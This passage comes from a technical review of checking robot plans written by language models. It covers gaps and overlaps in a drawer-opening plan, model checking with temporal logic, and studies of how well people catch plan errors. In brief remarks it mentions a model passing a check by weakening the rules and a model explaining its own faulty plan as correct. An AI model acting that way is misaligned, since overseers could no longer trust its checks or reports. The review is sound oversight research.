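The plans were also better than an operator could usually expect, since each was the best of four from the best combination of language model and plan format. Zentner and colleagues probably picked them by their success with scripted skills. If so, the zero-shot results already depended on simulated attempts at the supposedly new tasks. The paper shows how much the four plans differ when scripted skills carry them out, but not how well the trained networks would do with the first plan the language model wrote.

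All of these experiments took place in simulation, where the conditions come from exact positions. The results therefore measure how well the network turns correct answers into movement, but not the effect of wrong answers, which on a real robot would change the weights directly. At b = 10, a condition wrongly judged true alongside a correct one takes half of the mixture. If a true condition is wrongly judged false, the decoder can be left with the average of the whole plan.

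## What errors can be found in the plan itself before the robot moves?

Some errors are in the text of the plan and would remain even if the sensors and action decoder worked perfectly. A reviewer can look for them without a robot.

Errors of vocabulary are the easiest to catch. A program can check every skill in the plan against a list of the skills the robot has and a list of those the operator has forbidden for the task. It can also check the conditions, because the query answering function in Language-World comes with a list of the several hundred it supports. Some systems restrict the language model's output as it writes, so that an unlisted skill can't appear in the plan.

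Zentner and colleagues replaced each condition or skill that was not on their lists with the listed one whose spelling was closest. This kept their experiments running, but it would be a poor choice for a plan that someone has approved. Deleting "not" removes only three letters and a space, so the closest listed condition could be the opposite of the one in the plan. It would be safer to reject the plan or show the operator the replacement.

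Other errors come from how the rows fit together. A coverage gap is a state in which none of the plan's conditions is true. An overlap is a state in which two or more conditions are true and call for different skills. A plan can also lack a step or send the robot into a loop that never reaches the goal.

### The drawer plan in 16 combinations

In the drawer plan, row 1 opens the gripper, row 2 moves it above the handle, row 3 lowers it, row 4 closes it and row 5 pulls. The plan depends on four yes-or-no facts: whether the gripper is closed, near the handle, above it and around it. The table shows which rows have true conditions in each of the 16 combinations of these facts.

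| Near | Above | Around | True rows, gripper open | True rows, gripper closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 2 | 1, 2 |
| No | Yes | No | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| No | No | Yes | 2, 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Yes | No | No | None | None |
| Yes | Yes | No | 3 | 3 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 4 | 5 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3, 4 | 3, 5 |

Only 5 of the 16 combinations match exactly one row. Some of the others may be impossible. For example, if a gripper around the handle always counts as near it, four combinations can't occur. But at least three problems remain under any ordinary reading of the words.

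No row applies when the gripper is near the handle but neither above it nor around it. This can happen when an open gripper comes down beside the handle, or when the handle slips out of a closed gripper during the pull. The plan should recover from a slip by starting over, but row 1 applies only after the gripper has moved away from the handle, and no row moves it away.

Rows 1 and 2 overlap when the gripper is closed and far from the handle, as it can be at the start of the task.

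When the gripper is closed, near the handle and above it, only row 3 applies, so the robot lowers a closed gripper onto the handle. The overlap between rows 1 and 2 can cause this. If the arm moves quickly and the fingers open slowly, the gripper can come near the handle before it has opened. Row 1's condition then becomes false, and nothing in the plan opens the gripper any more.

### Repairing the plan

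An operator can fix all three problems by changing the conditions and leaving the skills alone.

| Row | Original condition | Edited condition | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closed and not near the handle | Closed and not around the handle | Open the gripper |
| 2 | Not near the handle | Open, not above the handle and not around it | Bring the gripper above the handle |
| 3 | Above the handle | Open, above the handle and not around it | Lower the gripper around the handle |
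| 4 | Open and around the drawer | Open and around the handle | Close the gripper |
| 5 | Closed and around the drawer | Closed and around the handle | Pull the drawer open |

The new rows 1 and 2 fill the gap by covering the case where the gripper is beside the handle, whether the gripper is open or closed. Adding "open" to row 2 removes its overlap with row 1, and adding "open" to row 3 stops the robot from lowering a closed gripper. Exactly one row now applies in each of the 16 combinations. If the gripper is around the handle, row 4 or 5 applies. Otherwise, row 1 applies if the gripper is closed, and row 2 or 3 applies if it is open.

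Rows 4 and 5 originally referred to the drawer instead of its handle. The word presumably referred to the handle, because a gripper doesn't fit around a drawer, but a query-answering function could treat the two as different objects. The edit also lengthens some conditions to three parts, so someone would need to check that these are on Language-World's list.

The definitions of "near" and "above" determine how serious the original problems are. If "near" means within 20 centimetres, many positions beside the handle count as near, and the gap is large. Reducing the distance to 5 centimetres shrinks the gap, but the gripper can then be above the handle without being near it. In that case rows 2 and 3 overlap, with row 2 moving the gripper to a point above the handle while row 3 lowers it. No single distance is likely to remove both problems. The edited plan avoids this trade-off because it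 doesn't use "near", but it still depends on what counts as "above" and "around".

The plan also lacks a way to finish. Row 5 still applies after the drawer is open, so the robot keeps pulling. This does no harm in Language-World, where every attempt has a time limit, but a real robot might strain against the end of the rails. A sixth row could make the robot let go once the drawer is open, but it would overlap with the other five unless each of them also required the drawer not to be open yet. Adding that condition brings the number of facts to five, which gives 32 combinations to check.

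A program can search any plan for gaps and overlaps. To find gaps, it tests whether all the conditions can be false at once. For the original drawer plan, this simplifies to

near ∧ ¬above ∧ ¬around

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". To find overlaps, it tests whether the two conditions in each pair of rows can be true together. Five rows have ten pairs. The number of combinations doubles with each further fact and passes a million at 20 facts, so nobody could check a long plan by filling in a table.

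### Turning the plan into a state machine

Finding a loop requires knowing which states can follow which. The plan doesn't contain that information, so someone has to add a description of what each skill does. The plan and the description together make a finite state machine, which is a list of states and the possible moves between them.

In *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models*, Yang, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) built state machines from the steps GPT-3 gave for tasks such as crossing the road. Their program, GLM2FSA, used grammar software to pick out the verb phrases and treated each one as an action unless a keyword such as "if" marked it as a condition. Each step became a state, usually with a transition to the next step. They describe their method as the first to formally verify a language model's knowledge for this kind of decision-making.

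A conditional plan has no steps, so its states have to be the situations the robot can be in. The table below lists these situations for the drawer. "Away" means not near the handle, and "beside" means near it but neither above nor around it. The moves depend on three assumptions about the arm: a closed gripper comes to rest on top of the handle when the robot lowers it, an open one may miss, and the handle may slip.

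| State | Original plan | Edited plan |
|---|---|---|
| Away, closed | Opens (to away, open) or moves (to above, closed) | Opens (to away, open) |
| Away, open | Moves (to above, open) | Same |
| Above, closed | Lowers (stays above, closed) | Opens (to above, open) |
| Above, open | Lowers (to around, open, or if it misses, to beside, open) | Same |
| Beside, closed | No row applies | Opens (to beside, open) |
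| Beside, open | No row applies | Moves (to above, open) |
| Around, open | Closes (to around, closed) | Same |
| Around, closed | Pulls (drawer opens, or if the handle slips, to beside, closed) | Same |

Engineers often write rules for such machines in linear temporal logic, which adds words about time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment from now on", F means "at some moment", X means "at the next moment" and U means "until". One rule for the drawer is

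G(lower → open)

which reads: at every moment, if the robot is lowering the gripper, the gripper is open.

A model checker is a program that searches the machine for a run (a possible sequence of states) that breaks the rule. It covers every run the machine allows, whereas trials cover only the runs that happened. If it finds a violation, it returns that run as a counterexample. In one counterexample for the original drawer plan, the robot moves its closed gripper above the handle and then lowers the gripper. No run of the edited plan breaks the rule.

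A second rule, F(drawer open), requires the drawer to be open at some moment. The original plan breaks it because a closed gripper above the handle stays there forever while the robot keeps trying to lower it. The edited plan also breaks it because, under the table, the open gripper can miss the handle every time, and then the drawer never opens.

Engineers usually handle this by adding a fairness assumption, in this case that an attempt eventually succeeds if the robot keeps trying. The edited plan then satisfies the second rule from every state, but the original still doesn't. Checking the plan can't show whether the assumption holds for the arm. An arm whose camera is two centimetres out of line may miss in the same way every time, and the proof would not apply to it.

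The machine also models the robot as carrying out one skill at a time. The controller that Zentner and colleagues trained mixes skills when conditions overlap, and the resulting motion may match neither move in the table. Removing gaps and overlaps first therefore makes the later proof more trustworthy. If exactly one row applies in every state and that row gets nearly all the weight, a machine with one skill per state is a reasonable description of the controller.

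### Model checking with newer language models

*VASO* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), the most recent work from the same group at the University of Texas at Austin, uses the counterexamples to improve the plans. One language model writes reusable instructions for a type of behaviour, and another writes a plan from them. Software turns the plan into a state machine, which NuSMV, a standard model checker, checks against the rules. If the plan breaks a rule, the first model receives a sentence naming the rule and revises its instructions. The paper tests this method on a wheeled robot and a quadcopter.

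One of the 11 rules is G(person observed → X stop), meaning that whenever the robot observes a person, it stops at the next moment. After fewer than 100 sample plans and under 20 minutes of revision per set of instructions, 97.2% of the results complied with the rules. Each plan's score is the share of the rules it satisfies. If 97.2% is the average score, a plan breaks about 0.3 rules on average, and between 3% and 31% of the plans break at least one. An operator could reject those plans, because the model checker identifies them individually.

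Yang and colleagues also check the rules against one another before any planning begins. For each new set of instructions, the model checker looks for at least one run that satisfies all the rules together. If there is none, the rules contradict each other and the language model has to rewrite its rules. This check can miss conflicts that arise only in some situations. For example, "Stop when you observe a person" and "don't stop before you reach the door" would pass because a robot in an empty corridor can obey both, but they conflict when somebody is in the corridor.

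### Language models as checkers

A different approach is to ask a language model whether a plan makes sense. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) combines this with temporal logic. The system translates the task description into a formula, then goes through the plan's list of actions one at a time. For each action, the system gives a language model the neighbouring actions and the facts named in the formula, and the model decides whether to keep the action, move it, delete it or add something before it. In the paper's example, a plan for making tea pours the tea twice but never adds a tea bag. The system deletes the second pouring and inserts a step to add the tea bag.

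Despite its name, VerifyLLM doesn't prove anything about a plan. A conventional program, Spot, checks that the formula is well formed, but no model checker compares the formula with the plan. The formula for the tea is

F(heat water) ∧ F(add tea) ∧ F(serve)

which requires each action to happen at some moment, in any order. A robot that served the tea before heating the water would satisfy it. To require the right order, the formula would need a part such as ¬serve U add tea, meaning that the robot does not serve until it has added the tea.

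Grigorev and colleagues tested the system on household plans written by small language models and compared the results with reference plans. The table gives the average number of errors per plan.

| Version | Missing actions | Extra actions | Order errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans before checking | 10.28 | 9.14 | 16.48 |
| VerifyLLM with Llama 3.2 (1B) | 11.18 | 9.13 | 15.12 |
| VerifyLLM with Claude | 10.17 | 8.32 | 9.47 |
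| VerifyLLM with Claude, without temporal logic | 10.25 | 8.25 | 9.80 |

With Claude, order errors fell by about 43%, but the number of missing actions hardly changed. Missing actions include the preparatory steps and safety checks that an operator would most want a checker to add. Removing the temporal logic made almost no difference, which fits with how little the tea formula expresses. Nearly all the improvement came from the language model. With the smaller Llama model, the plans improved little and left out more actions than before.

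The counts exaggerate how bad the plans were. An order error is any position where the plan and the reference have different actions, so a plan that omits only the first of four steps scores one missing action and three order errors. A sensible plan that does the task differently from the reference also scores badly.

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model only as a translator and a model checker to decide whether a plan produces the expected behaviour. The language model turns a plan written in ordinary language into a Kripke structure, which is a state machine with a list of the facts that hold in each state, and turns the expected behaviour into a temporal-logic formula. With GPT-5, the method classified plans from a simplified benchmark with an F1 score of 96.3%, a measure that falls with both false alarms and missed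 cases. The formal descriptions were almost always free of syntax errors, but a description without syntax errors can still describe a different plan, in which case the model checker's result may not hold for the original.

### What a proof covers, and whether the rule is right

A model checker proves that a plan satisfies a written rule in a model of the world. If a drawer is locked but the model has no locked drawers, the proof still holds in the model, but the robot will fail to open the drawer. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of safety in robotic manipulation, lists problems that a verified plan can still have, including incomplete facts, outdated perception, missing assumptions about contact, and geometrically impossible movements.

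Yang and colleagues say their guarantee holds only if the words in the rules correctly match the robot's states, observations and commands. A language model writes that match too. If "person observed" refers to a detector that misses people who are sitting down, the robot can run into a seated person without breaking the rule. *Multimodal Pretrained Models for Verifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) partly addresses this by using the vision model's confidence scores while the robot runs, since checking the text cannot remove errors in what the camera shows.

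A more basic objection is that the rule itself may be wrong. An engineer could miswrite a rule as easily as an operator could misread a plan, so verification may only move the error into the rule, which fewer people can read. The rule G(lower → open) is shorter than the drawer plan, but most operators would find the plan easier to understand.

Translation from ordinary language sometimes produces wrong rules. Argenziano, Umili and colleagues (2025), in *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning*, let farm workers describe a robot's activity in a vineyard in their own words. Lang2LTL turns the description into a temporal-logic formula, and a conventional planner then finds actions that satisfy it. Argenziano and colleagues tested the translation on more than 500 sentences that they had generated with GPT-3.5 and checked.

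| Version of the translator | Correct formulas, navigation | Correct formulas, other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Lang2LTL | 86% | 22% |
| With examples covering 11 of the 23 terms | 86% | 77% |
| With examples covering 18 of the 23 terms | 85% | 88% |

The tool was designed for sentences about places, so the examples taught it to recognise phrases about actions and conditions. Even the best version still got about one formula in eight wrong. In many of these cases, the tool had recognised every phrase and linked it to the right term, but the formula misstated how the terms were related in time. The planner cannot detect this kind of error, so it finds a plan that provably satisfies the wrong formula.

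A rule can also be correct but too weak. A robot that never moves satisfies G(lower → open), and so does a plan in which the gripper opens at the wrong moment and drops the object it was holding. Proving that a plan satisfies one rule doesn't show that it avoids dangers nobody wrote a rule for.

The search for gaps and overlaps uses only the plan's conditions and a judgement about which combinations of facts can occur. It needs no written rule, so a wrong formula can't affect it. The search finds the states beside the handle where no row applies, and the overlap between rows 1 and 2. It misses the missing finish, and it also misses the closed gripper being lowered onto the handle, because exactly one row applies in that state. Finding that problem takes a rule such as G(lower → open), or a reader who notices that the wrong row applies.

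A general safety rule can be used to check many plans. "Stop when you observe a person" applies whether the robot is opening a drawer or carrying a box, so specialists can spend a day on the rule and reuse it for years. Yang and colleagues keep their general rules fixed while the language model revises everything else, which at least prevents the model from passing the check by weakening them. An engineer can also test a rule by damaging a good plan. If someone removes "open" from row 3 of the edited drawer plan, the model checker should find a run that breaks G(lower → open). But the altered row would overlap with row 1, and the checker finds the violation only if the machine allows either row to run. If the machine always gives row 1 priority, the damaged plan passes, and the engineer learns that the machine doesn't match the controller.

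This reply is much weaker for rules that apply to only one task. Someone has to write "don't serve until you have added the tea" for that plan alone, probably in a hurry and perhaps with a translator that is wrong one time in eight. Reviewing the formula then takes about as much care as reviewing the plan. A counterexample still helps, because it briefly describes what the robot would do, and an operator who can't read temporal logic can see that tea should not come before hot water.

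## How well do people find errors when they review a plan?

A program can find a gap between conditions, but someone who knows what the robot is supposed to do has to notice when a plan does something else. Nobody reviewed the plans in Zentner and colleagues' experiments, so their results don't show how often a reviewer would notice. The closest evidence comes from three recent studies in which people worked with plans from language models, and from older research on home-automation rules. Those rules are lists of condition-action pairs, so they resemble conditional plans more than the step-by-step plans in the recent studies do.

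Few of these studies measured how many errors people found. Some mainly recorded whether people trusted a plan or felt in control of it, but someone can feel in control and still miss a serious mistake.

### Seeing and editing a robot's plan

In the *SHRIMP* study (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 35 people directed a pair of robot arms in one of three kitchen tasks: setting a table, preparing a snack or clearing a table. Participants typed a request, and GPT-5.1 turned it into a sequence of actions such as "pick" and "pour", without conditions. Each participant tried three versions of the interface. One showed no plan and only let them reword the request. Another let them reword the request and showed them the plan's main steps. The full version also let them expand each step, play it back in simulation and change details such as where an arm puts down a cup.

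Participants felt more in control with the full version than with no plan (3.50 versus 3.15 on a five-point scale) and rated the robot as more transparent (4.77 versus 4.34). Their ratings of the version with a visible plan didn't differ significantly from either. Schroder and colleagues conclude that people need to interact with a plan as well as see it.

Participants also reported a higher task load with the full version. This score, based on questions about effort and frustration, averaged 37.9, compared with 29.9 for the visible plan. The difference was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest task, where participants had little use for the extra detail.

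Participants rated control, transparency and task load themselves. Task success, which didn't depend on their opinions, didn't differ significantly between the versions. But it is a poor measure of how well people find errors, because Schroder and colleagues did not plant any in the plans or count how many errors participants noticed. Participants could also run the plan in simulation with every version, so someone who never saw the plan could still watch a cup land in the wrong place and reword the request.

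Some faults would have been hard to find by reading the plan. Six participants reported that similar requests produced different plans. Sometimes the model had put the steps in a different order, which left an arm where it couldn't reach its target. The new order would have looked harmless to anyone who didn't know the arm's joint limits.

### Accepting and rejecting plans

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, measured error detection more directly. They asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for an imaginary robot that uses two grippers to move balls between rooms. GPT-4o wrote most of the plans, and half of its plans were wrong. A wrong plan might leave a ball in the wrong room or have the robot set off from a room it wasn't in. Participants earned a bonus for correct decisions. They judged two plans in each session, so someone who guessed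 would get one right on average.

| Source of the plans | Plans judged correctly (of 2) | When participants decided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.52 | Before learning whether the plan was right |
| GPT-4o with explanations | 1.76 | After reading the explanation |
| GPT-4o with refinement | 1.38 | After the model had rewritten part of the plan |
| Conventional planning program, always right | 1.76 | Before learning whether the plan was right |

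Participants judged about three-quarters of GPT-4o's plans correctly without help. Explanations appear to have raised this to 88%, a statistically significant improvement, but each one told participants whether the plan was right before they decided. For example, a typical explanation said that the plan was wrong because the robot had not moved a certain ball. Participants could have judged every plan correctly by repeating the explanation's verdict, yet they went against it about 12% of the time. The result shows that people mostly accept a correct verdict, not that explanations help them find errors. A real operator wouldn't have a reliable verdict to read, and a language model's explanation of its own faulty plan might wrongly describe the plan as correct.

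The averages combine two kinds of mistake, accepting a faulty plan and rejecting a sound one. The conventional program's plans were always right, so every mistake was a wrong rejection, and participants rejected about 12% of the plans. If they rejected GPT-4o's sound plans equally often, they must have accepted about 36% of its faulty ones to average 1.52. The 36% is a rough estimate because participants trusted GPT-4o less than the conventional program. If that made them reject more of its sound plans, they accepted fewer of its faulty ones.

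In the refinement session, participants chose one of two lines in the plan, and the model rewrote everything from that line on. Participants judged the new plans, which could still be wrong, slightly less accurately than unrefined ones, although the difference was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may check a revised plan less critically because they assume that the planner has corrected itself. Trust was somewhat higher after refinement, but that difference wasn't significant either.

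If this suggestion is right, it matters for robots that people correct in words, as in Merlo and colleagues' system. Someone who checks a revised behaviour tree is probably looking for the requested change and could easily miss a mistake the model made elsewhere. Schroder and colleagues also criticise this system for limiting revision to verbal communication. One of their participants found it much easier to enter a position as a number than to describe it. An operator who changes one number also knows that the rest of the plan has not changed.

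### Over-trust in plausible plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study of 248 people who used a software assistant, rather than a robot, for six everyday tasks. GPT-3.5 wrote a step-by-step plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. About half of the participants could edit the plans before execution.

In a study by He and colleagues, participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers rated the quality of every plan from 1 to 5, and counted a participant's trust as calibrated if the person trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower. The ranges in the table cover groups of participants with different amounts of control over the assistant. The last column shows how often the assistant succeeded when it worked alone.

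| Task | Quality of original plan | Share with calibrated trust | Quality after editing | Correct outcome without human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 0.11–0.27 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | 3 | 0.11–0.21 | 2.9 | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 0.03–0.10 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 0.80–0.97 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 0.82–0.90 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% |
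| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 0.75–0.85 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% |

Participants mostly trusted both sound and flawed plans. They scored 0.50 on average, the same score as someone who trusted all six original plans would have received. Only about 13% of those who couldn't edit the plans distrusted a flawed one.

The currency task is the clearest case of over-trust. The request was to buy euros and then sell dollars, and the plan put both transactions into one step. The assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it always left one out. A tutorial had explained the format, but in the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, only 11% and 20% distrusted it. Among those who could edit it, between 10% and 13% got a correct outcome. The step made sense in ordinary English, and the error came from how the software would carry it out. Programmers could similarly misread the code-like plans for the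 robot arm by assuming that the order of the rows matters.

The other low figures reflect less badly on participants. The credit card plan was flawed, but the assistant completed the task correctly in 78% of cases when working alone, so participants had some reason to trust it. The trip plan had the top rating, so trusting it counted as calibrated, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The measure shows how well participants agreed with the researchers' ratings of the plans, not how well they predicted what the assistant would do.

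He et al. think the plans misled people because they were clear, well organised and covered most of each request. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine". The stakes were also low, since the money was imaginary and a good plan earned a bonus of £0.05. People might read more carefully before a real robot arm moves.

Editing slightly improved the currency plan but lowered the average quality of all three sound plans. For the alarms, participants who could edit the plan got a correct outcome in 75% to 82% of cases, compared with 89% to 95% for those who couldn't. Editing a conditional plan could also make it worse, since an operator who loosens one condition to fill a gap can create an overlap with another row.

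Even a perfect review would have left many failures. In 717 cases, the assistant carried out a plan with the top rating, and 235 of these still ended with a wrong result. Nearly all of these failures happened because the assistant filled in a detail wrongly or failed to produce a valid action. These errors arose after the plan was complete, so nobody could have found them in its text.

### How people read condition-action rules

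Home-automation users write rules such as "if it is past 6 pm, then turn the light on". This is called trigger-action programming, and *Situated Live Programming for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) names IFTTT ("If This Then That") as one of its most popular applications. A set of such rules has the same basic structure as a conditional plan.

People disagree about what trigger-action rules do, even though the rules look easy to understand. In *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, Huang and Cakmak (2015) distinguish events, which happen at one moment (a doorbell rings), from states, which last for a while (it is raining). They asked 60 people when various rules would take effect. Participants expected the action to start as soon as the event occurred in 76% of answers about rules with a single event, but as soon as the state became true in only 37% of answers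 about rules with a single state.

The conditions in a conditional plan are all states, and many of them combine two facts, such as "the gripper is closed and is around the drawer". Huang and Cakmak tested a rule with this structure, "if it is raining and it is between 3 and 4 pm". About 38% of participants thought the action could start at any time while both parts were true, and 30% thought it would start as soon as both became true. In a conditional plan, a skill gains weight as soon as its condition becomes true, so an operator who expects the robot to choose when to act would misjudge what happens next.

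People also disagree about when an action ends. Huang and Cakmak asked 42 participants in a second study about the rule "if it is snowing, then turn the thermostat to 75 degrees". Just over a third thought the thermostat would turn itself off when the snow stopped. The drawer plan is ambiguous in a similar way. Row 4 closes the gripper, and its condition stops being true once the gripper is closed. The plan doesn't specify whether the fingers keep squeezing while row 5 pulls. That depends on what the action decoder has learned to do, so two operators could interpret the plan differently without either misreading it.

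People easily forget to write a rule that undoes an action. The 42 participants had to write rules that kept the heating off except in cold weather. Thirty-three wrote a rule to turn it on, but only six of them also wrote one to turn it off. The drawer plan has the same kind of omission, because no row makes the robot stop pulling once the drawer is open. If people forget such rules when writing them, reviewers may well miss the omission too.

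*How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) identified ten classes of bug, related to control flow, timing and users' mistaken expectations. In an online study, 153 participants read rules, half of which contained a bug, and predicted what each rule would do. For most of the ten classes, participants found it harder to predict correctly when the bug was present. Predicting what a rule will do is a different task from finding a bug, but a reviewer who expects a faulty rule to work as intended has no reason to reject it.

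### Repairing faulty rules

*Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could find and repair faults. It gave 30 participants sets of rules for a simulated house. Each set was nearly right but sometimes produced the wrong behaviour, such as turning on a light when the room was already bright. Participants knew the goal and the problem, and they walked around the simulated house to see the fault happen. Ten participants then had to correct the rules without special tools.

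The table groups the five tasks by type of fault and adds a similar fault from the drawer plan.

| Fault | Tasks | Unaided participants with a fully correct repair (of 10) | Similar fault in the drawer plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule lacks a condition | 2 | At most 2 on each task | Row 3 doesn't require the gripper to be open |
| A rule has the wrong value | 1 | 5 | "Near" is set to the wrong distance |
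| A rule is missing | 2 | At most 2 on each task | No row stops the pull |

The wrong value was the easiest fault to repair because participants only had to change a time in an existing rule. With the other faults, they had to work out what was missing from the rules. These figures measure repair, which is harder than deciding that something is wrong. But participants also had advantages that an operator reviewing a plan before the robot moves lacks, because they already knew the rules were faulty and had seen the result.

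Misunderstanding the rules did the most harm. The rules had the form "if an event happens, while a state holds, then act". Participants confused these parts in 21 of the 50 unaided sessions, and none of those 21 sessions produced a fully correct repair. Some participants read the "if" part as a state that the system checks repeatedly. That reading would be correct for a conditional plan, which has no events, so this confusion might be less common there.

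Other mistakes would carry over to conditional plans. Some participants thought later rules would run only after earlier ones had finished. Zhang and colleagues suspect they were thinking of ordinary programs. Others tried to stop an unwanted action by adding a rule with the opposite action, instead of a condition that would prevent it. In a conditional plan, adding an opposite skill could create an overlap, and the controller Zentner and colleagues trained would then mix the two skills.

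### What happens when software helps

The other 20 participants used tools that suggested repairs. In one version, participants marked on a timeline which events should or should not have happened. In the other, the software inferred the problem from what participants did by hand, such as closing a blind that had just opened. Both versions searched for rule changes that would have prevented the problem, and participants chose among the results.

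Both tools helped a good deal when participants confused the parts of a rule. Of these sessions, 14 of 23 ended in a correct repair with the first tool and 12 of 20 with the second, compared with none of 21 without help. However, the second tool did little for the two tasks with a missing rule, because nobody was on hand to notice the problem and correct it.

With the tools, participants reviewed suggested repairs, and in 10 of the 100 sessions they rejected every correct one. One participant rejected a correct repair because she thought an extra condition would make the blind open more often. Participants also misread the text, for example by taking "above" as "below" or "open" as "close". Zhang and colleagues recorded this once without tools, 28 times with the first tool and 18 times with the second. They suspect that people are more likely to misread rules they did not write. Participants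 with tools also had several suggestions to compare, which may account for some of the difference. Operators who review a language model's plan also read rules they did not write, and missing a "not" in a condition would reverse its meaning.

Smaller studies support checkers that give explanations. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello, 2019) tested a tool that highlights possible problems in a set of rules and simulates the rules step by step. The tool helped 15 users identify and understand problems that are hard to discover on existing platforms. In *My IoT Puzzle*, feedback and explanations helped users find and correct conflicts between rules.

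People still have to agree that the checker's findings are problems. McCall, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, surveyed 447 people about tools that look for undesirable patterns. One such pattern is effectively an overlap, in which two rules have the same trigger but one locks a door and the other unlocks it. Participants did not always see the flagged patterns as undesirable, and the researchers concluded that examples were not enough to make people understand them. An operator who sees that rows 1 and 2 of the drawer plan overlap may likewise dismiss the warning unless the checker also reports that the robot will blend the two skills.

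McCall and colleagues also had people express their wishes by filling in templates with phrases such as "should always be active while". In some scenarios more than 90% of participants did this correctly, and in others nobody did. Templates could let operators write rules for a model checker without learning temporal logic, but the wording would need careful testing.

### Would trained operators do better?

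These studies tested ordinary users, not professional reviewers of robot plans. A trained operator who knew the robot, could run a simulation and had only five rows to read would probably do better than someone recruited online for half an hour. The studies provide some evidence for this, though less than one might expect.

Practice seems to help. Participants in Schroder and colleagues' study became more successful from trial to trial within a session of about 50 minutes. General technical experience helps less. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants with programming experience repaired rules somewhat better, but the relationship just missed statistical significance. Experience also got in the way on one task. Seven participants, six of whom had programmed before, gave up because they were determined to use a loop, which the rules don't support. In a study by He and colleagues, people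 with more experience of language models trusted the assistant more but were no better at telling sound plans from flawed ones. Training would therefore have to cover how this particular controller runs a plan, including that it ignores the order of the rows.

Short experiments don't test whether reviewers stay careful over months of work. Half of the language model's plans in Chen and colleagues' study were wrong, so participants had good reason to look for errors. Newer models make far fewer errors. In Salfity and colleagues' best run, an operator who approved all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's trees without reading them would have been right 96% of the time. Professional reviewers would find it hard to keep reading carefully when errors are that rare, and they would rarely get practice at spotting one.

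Simulation is probably the most useful aid, because people can see a cup fall without understanding the plan. Schroder and colleagues' participants ran their plans in simulation four to eight times on average, depending on the version of the interface. However, such aids only help if people choose to use them. Zhang and colleagues' participants could view how each suggested repair would have behaved in the past, but they did so in only 9 of 100 sessions.

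Simulation also reveals less about a conditional plan than about a fixed sequence, because one run shows every step of a sequence but only those conditions in the drawer plan that became true. If the handle doesn't slip in the simulation, the operator won't see the closed gripper get stuck beside it with no row to follow. Someone has to decide which mishaps to simulate, and the gaps and overlaps that a program finds in the plan would be a sensible place to start.

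Short plans are quicker to read, but people can still disagree about what they mean, as Huang and Cakmak's participants did about rules that were one sentence long. Adding detail can also cause problems. Some of He and colleagues' participants complained that the plans were too detailed, and Schroder and colleagues' participants found that the full interface took more effort. A developer could keep the plan short and state the controller's general rules once, for example that conditions are checked continuously and that two true conditions produce a blend.

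Researchers could fairly easily test how well people review conditional plans. They could give operators several versions of the drawer plan, some sound and others with one known fault, such as a closed gripper that comes down on the handle, a gap beside it or a missing row at the end. Operators would approve or correct each version, and the researchers would count missed faults and wrongly rejected plans for each type of fault. Repeating the test after operators had reviewed a few hundred mostly sound plans would show whether they were still reading the plans.

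## What happens when conditions must be judged from camera images?

Language-World's query answering function reads exact positions from the simulator, so its answer to "the gripper is above the handle" is always correct under its own definition of "above". A real robot has to work out where the handle is from camera images and other sensors.

Zentner and colleagues suggest judging the conditions with a visual question answering model, which answers questions about an image. They did not test one, and such a model would sometimes be wrong about what the camera shows.

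### Whether the robot checks the condition that the operator approved

A robot may check a different condition from the one the operator read. This can happen when software replaces an unlisted condition with the listed one whose spelling is closest, as it did in the tests with scripted skills. Suppose a plan contains the condition "the gripper is not touching the handle", and a made-up list offers these three:

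| Listed condition | Single-character changes needed |
|---|---|
| The gripper is touching the handle | 4 |
| The gripper is not around the handle | 6 |
| The gripper is not near the handle | 8 |

The software would choose the first, which means the opposite, even though the other two are closer in meaning. Language-World's list probably includes most simple conditions both with and without "not", but no list of several hundred can include every combination. Other small edits also change the meaning; for example, "the cup is in the box" and "the cup is on the box" differ by one letter.

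Zentner and colleagues also tried matching by embeddings, numerical codes that place sentences with similar meanings close together. They kept edit distance because the language models followed the expected wording closely enough for it to work. Embeddings should cope better with synonyms, but they may still place a sentence close to its negation, because the two share nearly all their words. With either method, the software should make the replacement before the review, so that the operator reads the text the robot will check.

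Even without a replacement, a condition's wording can omit the detail that decides the answer. In *VLM-driven Behavior Tree for Context-aware Task Planning* (Wake, Kanehira and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote a behaviour tree with the condition "cup contains liquid" and later judged that condition from the robot's camera. The condition doesn't specify whether a few drops at the bottom count. In one example, GPT-4o noticed some residue and answered "no" because there was no significant amount of liquid, a sensible reading that the operator who approved the text had not chosen.

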